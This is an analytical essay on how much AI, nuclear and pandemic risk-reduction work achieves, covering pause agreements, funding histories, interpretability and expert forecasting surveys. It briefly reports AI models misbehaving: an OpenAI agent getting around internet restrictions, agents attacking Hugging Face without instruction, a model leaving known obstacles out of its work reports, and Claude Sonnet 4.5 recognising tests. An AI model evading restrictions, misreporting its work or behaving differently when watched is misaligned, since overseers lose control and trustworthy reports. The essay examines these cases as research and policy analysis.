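In Gan's model, each country gets 2.5 points if both keep the agreement. A country that cheats gets 3.2 points if it succeeds and 1 if its rival finds out and both race. Cheating stops raising its expected score when the chance of discovery reaches 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. That requires r × w to be at least 0.383, where r is the monthly rate at which inspections detect cheating and w is the number of months a cheater needs to catch up. Inspections take 27 points from each country per unit of r, and the agreement gives each only 1.5 points more than a race, so neither will accept an r above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Dividing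 0.383 by 0.0556 gives 6.9 months. If a cheater could catch up faster than that, adequate inspections would take away more points than the agreement adds.

In Gan's main example, the agreement holds until 18.9 months into the pause. If it also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, it holds until month 25.5. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme, the agreement lasts 10.9 months. Agreements between equally strong rivals are also shorter. If a 12-month lead would be decisive, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if a six-month lead would be enough, it never works.

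Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The model leaves out false alarms and the risk that inspectors learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. It also sets a low standard for success, since inspections need only make cheating unprofitable on average. A 32% chance of discovery is enough for that, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time.

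The mechanism in Gan's model is more convincing than its dates. Computing power that accumulates during a pause makes a later breakout faster, and comparing the two countries' AI models would not reveal this. In Gan's model, a pause has a time limit only because research capacity keeps growing, so a treaty that also stopped the stock of chips from growing would remove the problem, but it would be much more expensive. The AI Futures Project has proposed a verified five-year pause, which would probably need either a limit on chips or much cheaper inspections.

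### Promises and pauses so far

Few commitments on AI have lasted three years so far. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. Export controls on chips have lasted longer, though they have changed several times.

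Anthropic promised in September 2023 to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The change is consistent with Amodei's later argument that companies should slow down together, but the original promise lasted only until competition made it hard to keep.

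OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks. In August it stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions. It resumed after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not good enough at staying within users' limits. Nearly two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

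The delay seems to have prevented a setback more than it produced progress. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Still, a short pause can have lasting benefits. The two-week halt in training would have achieved little by itself, but isolating models from the internet will help for as long as OpenAI keeps doing it.

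A president or a company made each of these commitments and could reverse it alone. A law takes longer to pass and to repeal, so California's disclosure rules may outlast stronger promises.

### If the danger passes quickly

How long a reduction lasts matters much less if most of the risk from AI falls within a few years. Some people expect a short transition, in which developers build systems far more capable than people and either lose control of them or learn to use them safely. Suppose 90% of the risk falls in the next three years. Halving the risk for those three years would remove 45% of the total, while cutting it by a tenth for 30 years would remove only 10%. A monitoring method that fails in 2030 may have lasted long enough, and Amodei's extra year or two could matter a great deal.

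This argument holds only if the danger ends when the first country or company gets through safely. In Gan's scenario, a race between two countries has an 80% chance of catastrophe if the first to finish can make the world safe, for instance by using its system to block dangerous projects elsewhere. If both pause for two years and continue safety research, the chance falls to 7%. If the follower's programme instead carries on after the leader finishes and creates its own risks, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 79%. The high starting figures are assumptions borrowed from the AI Futures Project, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on them much.

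The open-weight lag suggests that others would probably follow the leader within a year. Someone would have to stop them, protect the world against their systems or make sure they took the same precautions as the leader. A temporary reduction in risk is enough only if people use the time to arrange one of these.

Fast progress in AI would also lower the value of projects in other fields whose benefits take decades to add up. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that AI makes earlier gains irrelevant, either by solving the problem or by causing a catastrophe. The three-year intervention from the earlier example would then be better than the 30-year one, removing about 1.4 percentage points of risk instead of 1.5, while the 30-year one would remove about 1 instead of 3. At 6% a year the two are about equal, and at 3% the 30-year intervention is better, removing 2 points compared with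 1.5.

If funders accepted the 10% figure, those working on nuclear risk would put crisis hotlines and longer warning times ahead of deep cuts in arsenals. Those working on pandemics would choose early warning over refitting buildings, and those working on climate might choose preparation for extreme weather over emissions cuts whose benefits arrive after 2050. These choices could turn out badly if AI progress stalls, or if the obstacles turn out to be construction and politics, which AI may not speed up much.

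## How AI safety work can have no effect or do harm

Some interventions reduce risk only for a while. Others do nothing, or raise the risk they were supposed to lower. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of cutting the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by one point:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points

If a project has a 60% chance of cutting AI risk by 1 point and a 40% chance of raising it by 1 point, the expected cut is 0.2 points, a fifth of what its supporters hope for. If failure did no harm, the expected cut would be 0.6 points. The result also depends heavily on the odds of success, with the expected cut falling to 0.1 points at 55% and to zero at 50%.

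Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), calls this problem sign uncertainty. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, he imagines a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the chance of benefit stays the same but there is also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund projects that would probably fail if a few might succeed spectacularly, but that approach works much better when the failures are harmless.

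One remedy is to study first whether a project would reduce or increase the risk. In the 60:40 example, a perfectly reliable study would let a funder drop the project whenever it was going to do harm. The expected reduction in risk would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 points, so the study would add 0.4 points, twice what the project achieves without it. No real study is that reliable, but even a rough one could be worth more than another project of doubtful value.

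Useless work reduces tractability less than harmful work does. If a third of a field's $1.5 billion goes to projects that achieve nothing, doubling the budget in the same proportions still doubles spending on useful work, from $1 billion to $2 billion. The extra $1.5 billion reduces risk as much as $1 billion would if none were wasted. If some of the work is harmful, doubling the budget also doubles the harm.

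### Whether safety research speeds up AI

Companies can sell an AI model only if it does roughly what customers want, so research that makes models better behaved also makes them more profitable. Investors may then fund stronger models sooner, leaving less time to make them safe.

The best-known dispute about this concerns training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards alignment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, thinks the method did a lot to speed up AI.

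OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January about 100 million people a month were using it. Habryka argued that human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which software developers had been able to use for two years without nearly as much excitement. He thought ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

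Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3 and that a free chat window let far more people try it. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it was profitable. Withholding human feedback might have backfired, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then raced to catch up.

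Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI was $200–500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was 2–5% of it. Christiano accepted a figure of that size and estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, mainly because he expected much of the extra money to go to companies trying to build AI with human-level abilities.

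If dangerous systems were ten years away at the time, Christiano's estimate of two weeks was about 0.4% of the time left to prepare, and Habryka's estimate of 12 weeks was about 2.3%. If human feedback was entirely responsible for ChatGPT's effect and made all later safety research 1% more productive, it would have been worthwhile on Christiano's estimate and harmful on Habryka's. This comparison leaves out Habryka's other worry, that ChatGPT drew more companies into the race and made regulation harder.

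The benefits are also disputed. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, build on human feedback. But Christiano admitted that he had expected these methods to start working on models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need, so researchers could perhaps have waited. He was also judging his own work, though he guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI and that he had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

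This criticism applies most to work that makes AI agents reliable enough to run unsupervised, which companies would probably fund themselves. It applies much less to safety work that customers would not pay for, such as tests for hidden dangerous behaviour.

### Safety money at OpenAI and Anthropic

Christiano thought there was a better case that people worried about safety had done harm by helping to train language models at all. Some of them later founded companies, and funders who shared their worries gave them money.

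In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, $30 million over three years. The first year's share was about a third of OpenAI's spending that year. Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from the partnership than from the research it funded, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

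Critics say the grant gave OpenAI a reputation for responsibility, which helped it recruit people who cared about safety. In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board could not use its main power, dismissing the chief executive, so a seat on it gave less influence than it had seemed to in 2017.

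The grant's defenders can answer, probably correctly, that OpenAI's founders had already announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015 and would have found the money elsewhere. But that also weakens the original case for the grant. If $30 million was too little to change what OpenAI did, it was unlikely to buy much influence there.

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the main donor behind SFF's grants, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. The founders argued that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and that a careful company at the frontier could set standards for other companies.

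Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022 but did not release it until after ChatGPT. It published a safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within eight months. But Anthropic also gave OpenAI and Google another strong competitor, and this year it weakened the promise to pause that made its policy unusual. Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown got attention because he runs a leading AI company, but that company is also one reason the race is so fast. Nobody can know what OpenAI would have done if Anthropic's founders had stayed there, so Anthropic's net effect could be large in either direction.

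### Interpretability research and its uses

Research can also fail because nobody finds a use for the results. In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, made this complaint about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model and one of the most popular subjects in AI safety. He argued that other methods would probably work better for whatever people hoped to use it for.

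The main hope for interpretability research was to catch a deceptive model by reading its internal workings. But if a model would deceive people only when it had the chance, its internal workings may show no sign of deception during a test. Segerie quoted a comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which has no plans for what it would do in a jungle. He also worried that partial results would give people a false sense of control, and that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability.

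Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, though he agreed that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was more pessimistic. He thought attempts to explain a model piece by piece would need to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful, and estimated that a full explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would fill at least 200,000 pages.

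More than a year later, Segerie reviewed his claims. He now thought his warning that interpretability might speed up AI development was probably wrong. He had also underestimated sparse autoencoders, programs that split a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, some of which people can recognise. But he still couldn't name a realistic task outside interpretability itself where these detailed methods did better than older ones.

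Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, reached a similar view of its own work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, the team gave up its goal of near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, expecting detectors built from them to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team now chooses tasks with measurable results and uses whatever method works best. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead.

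The team's main example of useful work was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers found the pattern of internal activity that went with this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Without interpretability, Anthropic might have concluded from a flawed test that the model was safe. However, the method was quite simple, and Nanda (2025) notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it worked better than more complex ones, which partly supports Segerie.

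Anthropic has since developed a more ambitious tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe training two copies of a model together. One turns the original model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. The more closely the rebuilt activity matches the original, the more information the description must contain.

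Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The tool also produces false details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the text. Researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check them in other ways.

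Some critics think the pragmatic approach gives up too much. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who must always compete with cheaper methods will keep only the work that improves a score and stop trying to understand the models. That may be so, but scores at least let a funder see when work is failing. Segerie's criticism was mostly fair in 2023 and is weaker now that developers use interpretability tools to find faults in real models.

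### How AI governance could backfire

Muehlhauser once said that every time he investigated an AI intervention, he concluded that it was nearly as likely to do harm as good. If that means a 48% chance of harm and a 52% chance of an equally large benefit, the expected benefit is 4% of what it would be if the intervention were certain to help. He found this problem more often in governance than in technical research. For several years, Open Philanthropy therefore mostly funded research, training and advice, hoping to learn which policies would help.

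Safety rules could do harm if countries are racing to develop AI. Muehlhauser asks whether tighter rules in America and Europe would reduce the risk or move AI development to countries with lower standards. This is an argument against acting alone, and it is much weaker against an agreement that covers the main rivals.

Governance can also concentrate power, as Sastry and colleagues warned about chip controls. Exempting small developers spares them the cost of complying with the rules, but it doesn't stop an authority from abusing its powers.

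The third danger is a political backlash. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. AI companies and investors campaigned against it, and the governor vetoed it. In August 2025 investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. That December Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court. But California passed the milder SB 53 a year after the veto, and the failed bill may have helped it pass. The industry would probably have fought regulation anyway.

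Campaigners could also lose credibility by demanding too much too soon. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser thinks a lack of political will is the biggest obstacle to reducing AI risk, and that people who expect disaster should say so loudly. But he adds that public argument can have only a limited effect while the evidence is unclear and AI has caused few deaths.

These dangers are much smaller for some policies than for others. A company that must report serious incidents loses little ground to its rivals, and developing a better method of checking chips doesn't commit anyone to using it. Binding limits on AI development could remove far more risk, but their effect depends much more on who joins and who enforces them.

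### Whether AI is a normal technology

All these arguments assume that advanced AI could escape human control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject this assumption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, and most cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. They think people would keep control through the usual means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

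Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much safety work is misdirected. Whether a persuasive email is marketing or fraud depends on who sends it and why, which is information the model doesn't have. They therefore think defenders should strengthen email filters and other protections outside the model. They prefer such protections to restricting who may build or own powerful AI. In their view, restriction would leave the world dependent on a few companies, whose mistakes would affect everybody, and would give outside researchers less chance to find flaws.

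"AI as Normal Technology" argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. Whether that should deter someone from supporting them depends on how likely they think it is that AI is a normal technology. Suppose restricting AI would lower risk by two percentage points if AI could escape control but raise it by one point if AI is a normal technology, while building resilience would lower risk by half a point in either case. Restriction is then the better choice only for someone who thinks there is more than a 50% chance that AI could escape control.

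The July attack on Hugging Face is evidence for both sides. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, which makes it hard to believe that ordinary precautions will be enough. But software flaws and missed warnings made the attack possible, and those are problems any security engineer would recognise.

Resilience would not be enough against the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, since people can't recover from a disaster that kills everyone. But people who fear superintelligence and those who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor can both support much of the same practical work, such as repairing software, reporting incidents and screening DNA orders. They disagree mainly about limits on AI development and whether developers should publish their models.

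### Atoms for Peace and other well-meant harm

Every older field has examples of well-meant work that did harm. The best known in nuclear policy is Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. The United States would share nuclear technology for medicine, research and electricity, and countries that received it would promise not to use it for weapons. Eisenhower also proposed the agency that became the IAEA. He hoped to win allies and gain some control over a technology that was going to spread anyway.

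America gave research reactors to dozens of countries, many fuelled with highly enriched uranium, and trained thousands of foreign scientists, including more than 1,000 from India. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, scientists published previously secret methods for separating plutonium. Canada agreed to build a reactor for India, and America supplied the heavy water. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and described the test as peaceful.

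Matthew Fuhrmann found in a 2009 article in *International Security* that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. But countries that already wanted a bomb may have been keener to ask for help. In the same journal in 2017, Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to acquire weapons. He argued that nuclear power programmes attract more scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

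Atoms for Peace also produced the IAEA, whose inspections the Non-Proliferation Treaty later relied on. The policy gave countries a reason to join the treaty, which lets members share in peaceful nuclear technology. The Soviet Union, France and others would have sold reactors whatever America did. But America has spent decades helping to retrieve the highly enriched uranium that it and the Soviet Union sent abroad. More than 70 years after Eisenhower's speech, scholars still disagree about whether the policy did more good than harm.

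Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI resembles Atoms for Peace. In both cases, people who feared a technology helped others develop it in exchange for influence. The United States at least got inspections, and suppliers tightened their export rules after 1974, whereas Open Philanthropy got one seat on OpenAI's board.

The table compares cases from each field.

| Field | Well-meant work | Harm | How clear the harm is |
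|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Atoms for Peace | Helped India to make a bomb | Clear for India, disputed overall |
| Pandemics | Removing one of three virus types from the oral polio vaccine in 2016 | Outbreaks of that type paralysed more than 3,000 children | Clear within a few years |
| Climate change | Replacing CFCs with HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer | HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut them | Clear, though smaller than the benefit |
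| Advanced AI | Training from human feedback | Sped up AI by days to months | Disputed |

Polio officials could tell what had gone wrong because laboratories can trace a virus from its genes. Chemists could measure HFCs in the air. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how much one safety project sped up AI or reduced risk, so harmful work could continue unnoticed for longer.

AI probably differs from the other fields only in degree, because they have all faced similar problems. Gain-of-function researchers also made dangerous pathogens to study them, and Eisenhower also couldn't know whether sharing nuclear technology would make it safer. But a larger share of AI safety work might do harm. Solar panels hardly ever make climate change worse, and ventilation systems hardly ever make epidemics worse, whereas much AI safety research improves the systems people fear, and AI policy may change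 who builds them first.

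## Expert estimates of how much each intervention would reduce risk

When nobody can measure how much a project reduced a risk, researchers can ask specialists to estimate the risk with and without a policy, and how much a given amount of extra money would raise the probability that governments adopt it. Multiplying the fraction of the risk the policy would remove by the increase in the probability of adoption gives the share of the risk that the money would remove. One more step converts this to tractability, the share of the risk removed per doubling of spending.

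### Six nuclear policies and $500 million

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, has come closest to estimating how much each intervention would reduce risk. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median specialist said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%.

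Participants then estimated the risk again, assuming that governments had adopted each of six policies. One was a secure network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states to talk in a crisis. Another was a round of failsafe reviews, in which each of those governments would look for ways it might launch a weapon by accident or after a false alarm. Participants also forecast whether governments would adopt each policy, first as things stood and then if a non-profit team had $500 million to bring it about.

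share of risk removed = cut in risk if adopted × rise in the odds of adoption

In each cell of the table, the experts' median comes first and the superforecasters' second. The last column multiplies the others.

| Policy | Cut in risk if adopted | Odds of adoption without and with $500 million | Share of the risk that the money removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25%; 15% | 15% to 25%; 10% to 18% | 2.5%; 1.2% |
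| Failsafe reviews | 20%; 10% | 15% to 30%; 7% to 10% | 3%; 0.3% |
| Assessment of AI risks | 20%; 7% | 20% to 30%; 9% to 12% | 2%; 0.2% |
| End of the American president's sole power to order a launch | 10%; 3% | 10% to 20%; 4% to 5% | 1%; 0.03% |
| Ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests | 10%; 5% | 6.5% to 10%; 5% to 7% | 0.35%; 0.1% |
| Treaty to stop making bomb material | 9%; 3% | 5% to 6.5%; 5% to 9% | 0.14%; 0.12% |

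For the crisis network, multiplying by each group's estimate of the risk gives:

experts: 5% × 25% × 10 points = 0.125 percentage points

superforecasters: 1% × 15% × 8 points = 0.012 percentage points

The two groups' estimates differ tenfold, mostly because the groups disagree about how likely a nuclear catastrophe is. As a share of the risk, the estimates differ only twofold. By the experts' estimates, failsafe reviews would reduce risk slightly more than the network, but experts ranked the network first when asked where they would send the $500 million.

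These products are rough, because the person with the median answer to one question is rarely the person with the median answer to the next. Williams and colleagues also report the median of the experts' own estimates of how much the crisis network would reduce risk, which is 0.85 points, compared with the 1.25 points given by taking 25% of 5%. The median expert thought the money would multiply the chance of adoption by 1.4, which would raise it from 15% to 21%. Using the 0.85-point drop and this 6-point rise in adoption lowers the experts' result from 0.125 points to 0.051. The same substitution lowers the superforecasters' result from 0.012 points to 0.003. Individual experts differed by far more than this, with the middle half putting the drop in risk from the network anywhere between 0.02 and 4.4 points.

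In the study's best-known result, the median expert estimated that all six policies together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster estimated a 42% cut. These estimates assume that governments adopt all six policies, each of which is unlikely, so they make the risk sound easier to reduce than it is. If the adoptions were independent, the experts' probabilities of adoption without extra money would multiply to about one in 700,000. A government willing to adopt one policy would probably be willing to adopt others, so the true chance is higher, though still tiny.

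About 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought that ending the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons would raise the risk, because America could respond less quickly and its deterrent would be less credible. Nobody expected the crisis network to raise the risk, but some doubted that leaders would answer, since governments have sometimes ignored existing hotlines.

Smaller groups considered policies for particular rivalries. Twenty-five experts assessed a new treaty between America and Russia like New START, which was still in force at the time. Their median estimate was that a treaty would cut the risk by 20%. But they expected $500 million to raise the odds of a treaty only from 20% to 25%, so the money would remove 1% of the risk. Ten experts thought that regular high-level talks between America and China would cut the risk by 25%, and that money would raise the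 odds of talks from 45% to 55%. These samples are too small to be strong evidence, but the results are consistent with the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, in which money helped where governments were already fairly willing.

### From dollars to doublings

Converting these results to doublings requires a figure for current spending. If the $500 million lasts three years and private funders give $50 million a year to nuclear policy, the grant would raise spending over that period from $150 million to $650 million, which is log₂(650/150), or 2.1 doublings. If American non-proliferation programmes count too, at about $2 billion a year, the same grant is only 0.12 of a doubling.

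| Spending counted | Doublings from $500 million | Risk removed per doubling, experts | Risk removed per doubling, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private grants | 2.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Private grants and American programmes | 0.12 | 22% | 10% |

The lower row is too optimistic because it scales up the effect of an eighth of a doubling to a whole one, which assumes that the next few billion dollars would find policies as good as the crisis network. Funding all six campaigns would cost $3 billion, or about 0.6 of a doubling, and would remove 9% of the risk by the experts' figures and 2% by the superforecasters' (the totals of the last column in the earlier table). That is about 15% and 3% per doubling. Most of these figures fall within the 1% to 100% range that many users of the framework expect, but the range is too wide for this to be much of a test.

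Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because they asked about only one threshold, 10 million deaths. Larger wars probably account for much of the expected harm, and a policy might be better or worse at preventing them than at preventing smaller ones.

### Epidemics with help from AI

The institute used part of the same method for biology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, a much lower threshold than the nuclear one. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

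The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants expected no model to do that until after 2030. The researchers' test showed that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

The researchers then described a worse case, in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk in that case at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if leading models had to stay closed and be protected against jailbreaks, and if major economies made DNA companies screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove 68% of the total risk and nearly 90% of the risk that AI had added, a far larger share than any single nuclear policy would remove from nuclear risk.

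The comparison overstates the case for the safeguards, though. Participants assumed the safeguards would be adopted, and weren't asked how likely that was or how much $500 million would change the odds. The package also requires all leading models to be closed, which would take an agreement that covers Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. The estimated reduction is large because the scenario assumes AI helps novices make viruses, which adds a lot of risk. If AI doesn't help them, the safeguards would reduce risk very little.

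### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps novices with biology. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly chose 77 who could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Nobody taught either group, and participants had to work out which materials to ask for.

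The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. But models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

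Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). So the models of mid-2025 probably didn't triple a novice's chances, but they may have raised them by half or had no effect. The trial provides little evidence about people with laboratory training or about later models.

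Before the results were out, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report median predictions of 12% success without AI and 27% with it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters' predictions were closest to the results, at 8% and 16%, and virologists' were furthest from them, at 30% and 40%. The groups were small enough that chance could explain these differences.

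Three months later, after learning the results, 65 of the 77 gave new forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most of them had expected AI to at least double the success rate, so this modest change suggests that novices with chatbots were never their main worry.

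Participants also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A safeguard that completely cancelled the AI's help would therefore remove 0.4 of the 0.7 percentage points, or 57% of the risk. Participants didn't expect such a result soon. They guessed that 7% of an AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

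Experts in the first study said that the risk would be five times higher once a model matched the virologists. A model had already done so when Parry and colleagues asked their question, yet the median estimate was again 0.3%. The participants and the wording differed slightly, and some people may not have known about o3. But part of the explanation may be that people answer "what if" questions by reacting to the event described, and would change their estimates much less if it happened.

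### Surveys about AI risk itself

Studies of advanced AI have mostly used vaguer questions. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would reduce a given risk, assuming that the law required it and companies carried it out well. Incident reporting, independent audits before release and risk assessments before release did best, with more than 60% agreement in all four areas of risk. These ratings don't measure how much risk each measure would remove, since experts could all agree that a measure would reduce risk even if they thought it would remove only a thousandth of it. The survey also leaves out the political difficulty of getting measures adopted, which is much of the difficulty of reducing AI risk.

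In 2025 Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists whether spending about $10 million over two years would bring significant progress in each of 105 research areas. All but one of the specialists considered at least one area both important and tractable. But progress in a research area may not lower the chance of a catastrophe, as the history of interpretability shows.

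The best-known survey question about alignment comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, 36% of those asked called alignment harder than other problems in AI and 21% called it much harder, but most did not rate work on it today as more valuable than work on other AI problems. "Much harder" is difficult to convert into an estimate of tractability. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, tractability falls far more slowly than the work required grows, so alignment could be much harder than other problems without the next doubling of work on it being much less useful.

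The closest parallel to the nuclear study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and answer again. The 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would turn catastrophic by late 2030, first under existing practices and then if organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". With these efforts, the average estimate fell by 8 percentage points to 9% for AI misalignment, from 21.5% to about 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from 16.6% to about 7% for competition between developers.

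Each of these is a cut of roughly half, similar to the nuclear experts' estimate for their six policies. But the survey's definition of catastrophe includes any event that causes $100 billion of damage or more than a million deaths, and Hurricane Katrina exceeded the damage threshold. The researchers deliberately left the efforts undefined, so one expert may have imagined a voluntary code and another a licensing regime. The average severity score also fell by a similar amount for all 24 risks, from loss of privacy to weapons, so respondents may have applied a general discount for any effort instead of considering what would work against each risk.

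Comments in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, suggest why much of the risk remained. One expert thought dangerous abilities were hard to predict because they emerge as systems grow. Another called the concentration of power especially persistent, because the companies building AI are best placed to gain from it.

No AI survey seems to have combined named policies, odds of adoption and a sum of money, as the nuclear survey did, which leaves unclear how much a given sum would raise the odds of adoption. On the Delphi figures, $500 million would remove 0.8 percentage points of misalignment risk if it raised the odds of the "pragmatic" efforts by 10 points, but only 0.08 if it raised them by one point.

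### Published prices for removing risk

A few people have directly estimated the cost of reducing the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave a rough figure of $200 trillion per "world saved". The estimate was for research to speed up the response to new pandemics, which was easier to model than AI safety. Cotra hoped that money spent on AI would reduce more risk per dollar.

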